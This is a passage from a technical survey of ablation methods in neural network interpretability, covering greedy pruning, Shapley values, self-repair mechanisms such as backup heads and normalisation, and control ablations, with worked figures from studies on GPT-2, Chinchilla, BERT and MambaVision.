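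Shrestha and colleagues applied this procedure to layers. They tried removing each layer, kept the removal that left the best benchmark score, and then tested every remaining layer again. Choosing seven of 28 layers this way takes

28 + 27 + 26 + 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 = 175

trials, whereas testing every possible set of seven would take about 1.2 million.

Greedy removal chooses one component at a time, so it can miss the best group to remove. Suppose components A and B are useful only as a pair, so removing either one or both lowers performance by 0.2. Components C and D do separate jobs, and removing each lowers performance by 0.15. To remove two components, the greedy procedure takes C and then D, for a total drop of 0.3. Removing A and B would lower performance by only 0.2, but the procedure never starts with either because removing one alone causes a larger drop than removing C or D.

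The results with real models were mixed. After retraining on the same instructions, greedily pruned Qwen kept 52.5% of its average score on the written tests, compared with 46.8% for Block Influence. Greedy pruning did worse than Block Influence in both Llama (53.6% against 63.4%) and Mistral (29.2% against 42.1%). Since the models had been retrained, these figures don't directly measure whether the procedure found the least harmful removals. The layers whose removal does the least harm at first may not be the ones whose work the rest of the network can most easily relearn.

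### Neuron Shapley

Another approach is to measure the effect of removing a component from many versions of the network, each with different parts already removed. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used Shapley values, which average this effect over all orders of removal. They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which detects one pattern across the picture. They describe the filters as "zeroed out", but they replaced each filter's output with its mean.

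Trying every order is impossible, so they sampled random ones. In each order they removed filters one by one, credited each filter with the drop in accuracy its removal caused, and stopped when the network was close to useless. They then concentrated the sampling on filters whose rank was still uncertain. Even so, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. They report around 45 million runs of the network on batches of 128 images, but the figures they give (3,000 orders, most stopped before 1,500 removals) multiply to only about 4.5 million.

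The method was good at finding important filters. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 filters at random had no effect.

It also did better than single removals at finding filters important for one class, and it found harmful filters, which a search only for drops in accuracy would have missed. In a separate network that classified gender from photographs, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

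Inception-v3 fails once about 10% of its filters are removed, so stopping early means nearly all the measurements come from networks that still have more than 90% of their filters. A component with many substitutes will score close to zero if those substitutes are rarely all removed in such networks.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) extends the idea to the layers of large language models. It estimates each layer's contribution using a surrogate that needs less compute, and it accounts for how layers depend on one another. The paper reports that on LLaMA-2-7B, this method preserved multiple-choice performance better than other ways of choosing which layers to remove, and that its advantage grew as more layers were removed. Layer removal tends to damage multiple-choice performance least, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method protects long reasoning.

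### Idle parts or shared work

When a network keeps working without most of its parts, the missing parts may have been idle, or they may have shared work that the remaining parts can do without them. For example, two networks could each have three times as many components as functions. In one, any of three components can perform a given function. In the other, a third of the components each perform a different function and the rest do nothing.

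Both networks can lose two thirds of their components without losing any function if the components are removed in a perfect order. Engineers therefore can't distinguish the two explanations using curves plotted by removing the least important parts first. They can do so by removing components at random, because a function with three copies is lost only if all three are removed, which happens with a probability of about f³ when a fraction f of the components is removed.

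| Components removed at random | Functions lost with shared work | Functions lost with idle parts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 80% |

As more components are removed, the damage grows slowly at first and then faster if the components share work, but grows in proportion to the number removed if some of them are idle. The table counts functions, while real surveys usually measure accuracy. Accuracy can also stay flat for a while if many components each add a little to the right answer's score, but this is also a form of shared work.

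Inception-v3 fits the sharing explanation better. A random tenth of its filters includes, on average, only three of the 30 most important ones. Removing the top ten together lowered performance by 36 points, so losing three of the top 30 might lower it by about ten, but losing a random tenth destroys the network's performance. Most of that damage must come from filters that look negligible individually, or from the disturbance of replacing more than 1,700 outputs with constants at once.

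The near-zero Shapley values of most filters are weak evidence that those filters do nothing. The values of all 17,216 filters must sum to about 0.74, the network's accuracy, so they average about 0.00004. Ghorbani and Zou set their error tolerance at 0.0001, so their method could not reliably distinguish a filter that contributes an average amount from one that contributes nothing. They designed it to find the top 100 filters, not to measure the rest.

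Morcos and colleagues deliberately used dropout to make networks copy information across units. They trained networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, and made some of them memorise randomly assigned labels. They predicted that each network would make only enough copies to survive its dropout rate. The memorising networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed roughly matched the dropout rate, then declined quickly. Networks trained on the true labels held up much better past that point, and about equally well regardless of the dropout rate, so their robustness must have come from something other than dropout. Perhaps the true pattern takes fewer units to represent than a list of arbitrary labels.

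Some parts are idle. Morcos and colleagues found feature maps with no activity in some of their networks. Shrestha and colleagues could remove certain early layers of Qwen with minimal effect on any of their three tests, which is at least consistent with those layers being idle. But each additional test can reveal more uses. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed the layers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model one at a time and tested it on AIME 2024, they found that almost every layer contributed to the model's ability to benefit from longer thinking.

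The claim that most layers in large language models are idle therefore has little support, although the evidence comes mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have more spare layers. It is harder to tell what kind of sharing takes place, because the damage curve looks the same whether the substitutes are always active or are dormant backups.

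## How the rest of the network responds to a removal

Researchers compare the direct effect of each later component in the intact and ablated models to find out whether a substitute was already active before the ablation. A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit of a chosen word. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding, with the normalisation divisor held at its intact value. If removing one component raises the direct effect of another, the second has made up for part of the loss.

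### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, attend strongly to the correct name and copy it to the output. When the researchers simulated each of these heads attending only to a given name, that name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logits of the names they attend to.

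Ablating the name movers, which appeared to write the answer, caused other heads that normally contributed little to copy the name in their place. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers and considered them the most surprising case of redundancy in the circuit.

Gong and colleagues measured this handover in 2026. On their prompts, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29. The combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. These heads already favoured the right name in the intact model, unlike B in the toy backup case, which outputs 0 until A fails, and they favoured it more with each name mover removed.

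To check whether this extra output mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 (coincidentally the same as the backups' original direct effect). The backups had gained 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably compensated for part of the effect of holding the backups fixed.

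The response also depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they instead removed groups of three other heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage and change in the output, the figure was 40%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The backups got their label from a similar test, which partly explains the 94%, but the contrast shows that they respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

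### The Hydra effect

Backup heads might have been peculiar to one small model and one type of sentence. McGrath and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt, they ablated each attention layer and MLP block one at a time at the last position, using outputs from 15 other prompts as replacement values. After each ablation, they recorded the logit of the word to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

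For most prompts and layers, an ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would cause. One would expect at least that much damage, because ablation deletes what the layer writes and may also disrupt later layers that read it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They also found that many late MLP blocks, which lower the leading word's score in the intact model, did so less strongly after the ablation.

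At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the later response at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in downstream change. This percentage measures how consistent the response was across prompts, not how much of the loss it restored. It would be 100% even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

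The name also poorly describes the response to ablating layer 23. Almost all of that response came from MLP blocks that suppressed the answer less, and very little came from attention layers taking over. Attention played a larger part after ablations at earlier layers.

Comparing direct effects on the answer cannot detect every kind of repair. In Chinchilla, early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through later layers. If something replaced the information that an early layer supplies to later ones, the comparison could miss it.

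### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated individual attention heads on general text. They tested Pythia-1B, an open language model, on a million tokens from its training data, then repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama, with less text for some of them.

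They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one from unrelated text, which on average adds about 0, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the network have made up for 60% of the head's lost contribution.

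Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete. Even for the same head, the repair varied between tokens from almost nothing to more than the loss. When it exceeded the loss, removing a head that favoured the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the direct effect on a token and how much ablation lowered the correct token's logit. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

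The rest of the network only partly repairs the loss of a component, so the few components that matter far more than the others should still stand out under ablation. The ranking is less reliable for components of middling importance. If one head has a direct effect of 1 and the network repairs 80% of its loss, ablation gives it a score of 0.2. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 and only 20% repair scores 0.4 and ranks above it.

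### Heads that copy more or suppress less

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* how attention heads in GPT-2 small produce part of this repair. When the name movers write "Mary", the later backup heads attend less to "Mary" in the prompt. These heads copy what they attend to, so they add less to the logit for "Mary". Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more strongly.

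The negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and they attend more to a name that earlier components already favour. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend to the name less and so suppress it less. This also raises the logit difference, although no new component has begun to copy the name.

This kind of suppression is also useful outside the indirect object task. Given "All's fair in love and", early components may predict "love" because it has just appeared. One of the two negative heads then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything this head does except copy suppression, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

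To measure how much the two negative heads contribute to self-repair, researchers ablated name movers on the indirect object task and compared the direct effects of later heads before and after. The negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. That total is a net figure, so a fall in one head's contribution offsets a rise in another's, and it comes from one task in one model. The negative heads also compensate for each other. If the earlier one is ablated, the word it would have suppressed keeps a higher logit, and the later one suppresses it more.

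The signal that the backup heads respond to is less clear. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' output as it reached the later heads and removed the residual stream direction that raises the right name's logit. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must depend on something else in the output, which the experiment did not identify.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a word's logit, and a later neuron responds to that contribution by adding −0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but together they add only 0.3x. If an experimenter zeroes the head and the neuron's contribution also goes to 0, the logit falls by 0.3x. The formula then gives 0.7x of self-repair, all of it because the neuron no longer cancels part of the head's contribution, an effect Rushing and Nanda call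 anti-erasure.

In Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP block and looked at the tokens where that block repaired the most. The neuron with the largest response usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last block's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

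The neurons that respond most to a removal differ between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last block change slightly and largely cancel one another out. Adding up only the most helpful neurons can give more than 100% of the repair because it leaves out the neurons that made the loss worse.

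### Normalisation

A network can show self-repair even if no later head or neuron responds. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP block in a layer read the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair when they ablated such heads.

Let S be the normalisation divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. The logit is a weighted sum over the residual stream, divided by S. If the ablation changes only the head's own output, the new logit is

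(S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE),

where ΔDE is measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term is the effect of rescaling what was already there, and the second is the rescaled loss.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.3, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.3) = −0.306. The net change is −0.006, so a 2% change in scale offsets nearly all of the loss. At a ratio of 1.03, the logit would rise by about 0.14, and the ablation would appear to have helped.

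The rescaling also affects the other tokens' logits, so this example exaggerates how much of the prediction survives. If a competing token has a logit of 10 and the head doesn't write to it, its logit rises to 10.2. The correct token's lead then falls from 5 to 4.794, a loss of 0.206. Measured by the logit difference, normalisation offsets about a third of the removal's effect, rather than 98%. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit over all tokens, which corrects for a shift common to all of them but not for the rescaling.

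A head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream and shrinks the divisor. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effects were highest. The divisor shrank (S/S′ above 1) on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head's direct effect had been to increase it. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three types of ablation had similar effects on the divisor.

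Across many layers of several models, normalisation made up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average. This figure is a rough indication, as Rushing and Nanda say, because they used only tokens where the head had a high direct effect, and counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. Without those limits, extreme ratios dominated the average.

Other experiments found a smaller role for normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the response they checked, but they moved a neuron towards the value it has on a matched statement, which need not shrink the stream as deleting an output does. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their values in the intact network, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The other heads had also appeared to grow in importance, but their average change fell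 below zero with the divisors fixed, so rescaling in this case had mostly made unrelated heads look like backups.

### The same weights with a different input

The weights stay the same during all of these responses, so no learning is involved, and each later component computes the same function as before from a different input. Normalisation shows most clearly that a response needs no mechanism for detecting damage, since its effect comes from dividing by a smaller number. The term "self-repair" can nonetheless suggest that the network detects a fault and corrects it, and Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally.

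Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that the opposition between components is already present in the intact model. In each of their four models, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. They set the core to different doses on their scale (1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the matched statement's activation) and measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. Between −1 and 1, the results were close to a straight line:

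contribution = own + γ × dose,

where "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0 and γ is a fixed slope.

Suppose a component has an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −2, so that it contributes 1 − 2 × dose. At the normal dose of 1, it contributes −1 and works against the verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributes 1 and supports the verdict. An experimenter who compared only these two runs might conclude that the ablation had switched on a backup component, although the component's contribution follows the same line in both.

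Sixty-eight of the 81 later components that the core could influence had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 components with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

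This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup name movers are already active in the intact model and become more active with each name mover removed. It is weaker evidence against abrupt switching, because each point on a line is an average over hundreds of pairs of statements. If a component switched on suddenly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still change smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test at half doses doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

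They also present the rule as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda doubted could exist. The rule describes the size and direction of a component's response, but not how the component produces it. For example, a head that attends more to a name and a neuron that erases less could both have negative slopes. Several mechanisms can follow the same rule, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

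### Why self-repair exists

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because it trains a network to work without some of its components. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because Chinchilla 7B learned to compensate without dropout. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. However, Pythia models also use separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

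Self-repair looks wasteful in a model trained without dropout, since it protects against damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that weight updates may occasionally break a component during training, which would give an advantage to networks that can cope with the loss. They call this "natural dropout" and present it as a conjecture. No experiment described here has tested it directly.

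Rushing and Nanda prefer to explain repair as a side effect of how transformers build up an answer. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error that remains in the answer so far. Suppose several heads can copy a name, but each does so only when the stream indicates that the name hasn't been copied yet. Normally the earliest head copies it, and the resulting change in the stream keeps the later heads inactive. If an experimenter removes the earliest head, that change doesn't occur, so the next head copies the name.

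Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis well. They took the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied it by three and added it to the head's own input. The head then wrote less of the same thing, as expected if its output signals that the task is done. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation, so they do more than compensate for ablated heads. But other heads wrote more when they received their own output, and the heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply to only some heads.

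Copy suppression gives a more specific reason to see repair as a by-product. McDougall and colleagues found that the main copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. They speculate that such heads may form to limit overconfidence or to correct naive copying by earlier layers, among other reasons. Under either explanation, the head is useful in every normal run, and the repair after an ablation requires nothing extra from the model.

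*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that training a model further on indirect object sentences increased the self-repair of one name mover head, steadily at first and then with an abrupt change. Self-repair is measured in logits, so it can also grow because the head writes more and there is more to repair. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the backups improved.

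In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The models could often still predict the next number correctly. Ablating half or even all of the heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average across layers. Robustness therefore doesn't require training on damaged inputs. But a long arithmetic sequence repeats its rule many times, so the surviving numbers may be enough to predict the next one. Garg and Beck treat recovery from a damaged input as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

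The by-product explanation is the most convincing on current evidence, because it accounts for normalisation and copy suppression without assuming that networks need protection from ablation. It doesn't yet explain why particular backup heads form.

### Freezing later components

The most direct way to exclude repair from a measurement is to hold every later component at its value from the intact run, which leaves only the ablated component's direct effect. This works for the name movers, which write the answer themselves, but it misses most of the effect of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

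Freezing also fails to distinguish erasure from repair. In the example where the head adds x and the neuron adds −0.7x, the head's measured effect is x if the neuron is frozen and 0.3x under plain ablation. The first value is what the head writes, and the second is how much the head changes this network's output.

Rushing and Nanda suggest holding only the normalisation divisor fixed, which prevents rescaling but leaves the responses of heads and neurons in the result. They also suggest path patching, a technique from Wang and colleagues' study that replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the network. It measures only what travels along those routes.

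If the backups are known, an experimenter can freeze only those heads. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues compared several sets of eight heads. Freezing the eight they ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the previously identified backups, so the earlier list was probably incomplete. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37, so a small drop is hard to interpret.

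All these versions also take the model off-distribution, because the frozen components hold values they computed while the ablated component was still present.

### Removing the backups too

The alternative is to ablate the main components and their backups together. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, and ablating one component at a time misses that excess. However, the joint figure doesn't show how much each group contributed in the normal run, because it combines the backups' original contribution of 0.57 with the capacity that appeared only after the name movers were removed.

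Joint ablation also requires a complete list of backups. Gong and colleagues' search starts from a set of known main components, so it can't find the backup of a component that nobody has identified. They tested how well the known circuit accounts for the change in the full model's logit difference when the name movers are removed. The error was 0.47 without the backups, and adding the eight heads their search selected reduced it by only about half, to 0.24.

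The search worked less well beyond this example. Gong and colleagues froze one head at a time after various removals and compared the harm to performance with their ranking of the heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.123. In eight other language models, they used the search to complete circuits that continue repeated sequences. The heads it selected did better than random ones in all eight models, but in three they did no better than the next heads of the same type.

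## Ablations compared with control ablations

Gong and colleagues removed eight random heads as a control ablation, which shows how much damage any disturbance would do. Without such a comparison, a drop in performance is weak evidence that a network needed what the ablated component computed, because an arbitrary change of the same size at the same place might have done as much harm. The component may also do something that every task requires, in which case the damage is real but reveals little about the task under study.

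The table lists the three main controls and the explanation that each one can rule out.

| Control | What it shares with the real ablation | What it rules out if the real ablation does more damage |
|---|---|---|
| A random set of equal size | The number of components or directions removed | Losing any set of that size would do as much damage |
| A shuffled change of equal magnitude | The size of the change and the place where it enters | The network is simply fragile at that place |
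| Another task's circuit | The method that selected the components | The components matter about equally for every task |

To make a shuffled change, the experimenter calculates the change that the real ablation makes to the residual stream, then reorders its entries. If a component outputs (3, 1, 0) on some input and its mean is (1, 1, 2), mean ablation adds (−2, 0, 2) to the stream. Shuffling could turn this into (0, 2, −2), which has the same length and is added at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the component computed.

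### Removing a property from BERT

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses such a property by removing it. Using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), they trained a linear probe on the activations from which BERT predicts words, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

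In one experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94.1%. Deleting information about grammatical relations, such as whether a word is a subject or an object, lowered accuracy to 7.1%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 12.3%. The gap was much larger for fine-grained parts of speech, where deleting the information lowered accuracy to 12.3% and deleting random directions lowered it to 56.5%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses both properties to predict words.

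Probes could also find the beginnings and ends of phrases with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing. Deleting this information slightly improved word prediction, so BERT apparently did not use it at that stage. The result differed when the word to be predicted was hidden. Deleting information about the ends of phrases then lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

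Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the visible-word experiment for three properties and also tried two gentler ways of removing a property. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activation of all the other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

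| Method | Grammatical relations | Parts of speech, 45 classes | Parts of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the repeated INLP experiment, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore see no causal link between the INLP removals and BERT's behaviour in those cases. But the controls deleted all or nearly all of BERT's activations, so they can't show whether the INLP removals deleted something important. The activations have 768 dimensions. The control for grammatical relations deleted 779 random directions, which leaves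 nothing, and the control for fine-grained parts of speech deleted 765, which leaves three dimensions. An accuracy of 4.7% is probably what BERT gets by giving the same answer every time.

The gentler methods deleted at most 45 directions, and with them, removing the property did more damage than the control in all three cases. The original study was therefore probably right that BERT uses these properties, but it greatly overstated how much. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points with INLP in 2020, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Probes were 14.3% accurate after either of the last two methods, compared with 11.4% for guessing. The extra damage from mean projection therefore probably comes from deleting something besides the property, although some of the property could also remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

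The damage was also concentrated where one would expect. Removing information about coarse parts of speech with mean projection lowered BERT's accuracy by 68 points on determiners such as "the" and didn't change it on verbs. Removing it with INLP also lowered accuracy on verbs and nouns.

Elazar and colleagues used a second control, which restores the removed property. They attached the correct labels to the altered activations and retrained the part of the model that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8% in the original study. In the later experiments, it reached 87.1% after INLP and almost 97% after mean projection or LEACE. Accuracy can exceed the intact model's 94.1% because the labels and retraining help even when nothing has been removed. In the original study, they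 raised accuracy on unaltered activations by three to four points, so full recovery would be about 97 or 98%.

Even with the gentler methods, removing an equal number of random directions is a weaker control than it looks, because it may not change the activations by an equal amount. Deleting 41 random directions out of 768 removes about 5% of the variation in the activations on average. The directions that separate the classes probably contain more than their share of that variation, so removing them is a bigger change as well as a more specific one.

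### Shuffled changes in an image classifier

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia directly matched the size of the control change to that of the ablation. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read the patches of an image in sequence and carry information from one to the next. The smallest version has six of each and correctly classified 82.2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which come from 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced each block's output with its mean and compared the damage with that caused by ten shuffled versions of the same change.

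Replacing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.016 points less than the shuffled one. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy loss (real minus shuffled) was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the margin of 0.10 points either way that the researchers had set after a pilot run.

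Ablating the block with the largest effect lowered performance by 1.13 points, while shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points. An ordinary survey, which lacks this control, would rank the block as the most important in the model. Some positions in the network are more fragile than others. A change about 19% as large as the residual stream lowered performance by 0.58 points at one attention block and by 0.08 points at one Mamba block.

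Averaging over blocks can hide large differences, however. Kousar and Zia ran the same test on DeiT-Small, a classifier with attention layers only. Its average difference was also small, at −0.11 points, but in the second layer the real ablation lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and the shuffled change by 5.4, a difference of 4.2. In the first layer the real ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled change by 10.1. The average is small only because the first layer's large difference offsets smaller ones in the opposite direction at the second layer and several others. The results for individual blocks are therefore better evidence than the pooled interval. In the smallest MambaVision, the largest difference was 0.19 points, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of 12 blocks, compared with seven of 12 layers in DeiT-Small.

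The first layer of DeiT-Small also shows that a shuffled change is not a neutral disturbance. Shuffling can move large values into positions that normally hold small ones, which may be unusually harmful. As a check, the researchers kept every number in its place and reversed randomly chosen signs, so that (−2, 0, 2) might become (−2, 0, −2). In MambaVision this gave an average difference of −0.005 points, close to the result from shuffling. Neither control matches the direction of the real change, so a real ablation could do more damage than both because the network is sensitive to that direction in general.

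Kousar and Zia add that removing a block from MambaVision does little damage. The average loss was 0.34 points per block, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, another classifier that uses only attention. An ablation that does 0.1 points of damage can hardly do a full point more than a control. The researchers therefore divided the typical difference between real and shuffled damage by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure MambaVision resembles Swin-T, and it stands out mainly because removing any one block does so little damage.

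The near-equality also depends on the metric and the images. Real and shuffled changes had different effects on the probability of the correct class at almost every block, even where accuracy was the same. On images with added noise, ablating the first Mamba block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than shuffled changes did, compared with a difference of 0.08 on clean images. The block's output may therefore help with noisy images, which a test on clean images would not show.

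One shuffle isn't enough for a control. In the largest MambaVision, ablating each of three blocks seemed to do 0.12 to 0.14 points more damage than a single shuffled change. With ten shuffles, the differences shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 points and were no longer significant.

Removing many blocks together gave a clearer result, as in the earlier group removals. Ablating all six attention blocks in the smallest model lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Across three model sizes and both types of block, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

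Some of this could happen with any set of changes that push the residual stream in the same direction. Two changes of (2, 0) add up to (4, 0), which has length 4. If the experimenter shuffles the second into (0, 2), the sum is (2, 2), which has length only 2.8. Shuffling each block's change separately therefore makes the control too mild. Kousar and Zia also ran a control that shuffled the changes from all the blocks in one stage of the network in the same way, which keeps them aligned. For the attention blocks, this raised the control's effect from 4.2 to 7.8 points, still far below 20.6. Across all the groups, the combined effect of the aligned controls was 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their single effects.

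The attention blocks therefore jointly carry information the model depends on, even though the tests of single blocks barely detected it. The evidence for pairs was weaker, since only one of the four pairs with the strongest interactions did significantly more damage when ablated than an aligned control.

### Ablating another task's circuit

A component can pass both of these controls and still be equally important for every task. Double dissociation tests for this with two components and two tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by Li and Subramani extended the comparison to six tasks and five language models. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters.

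They scored components with EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a component's activation came from a different prompt. For each of 1,000 prompts, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

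Their measure of specificity compares two drops in accuracy on the same task:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. The researchers also built circuits from individual MLP neurons. In the table, "reuse" is the median share of the parts selected for one prompt that also belong to the task's circuit.

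| Parts | Selection method | Reuse | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

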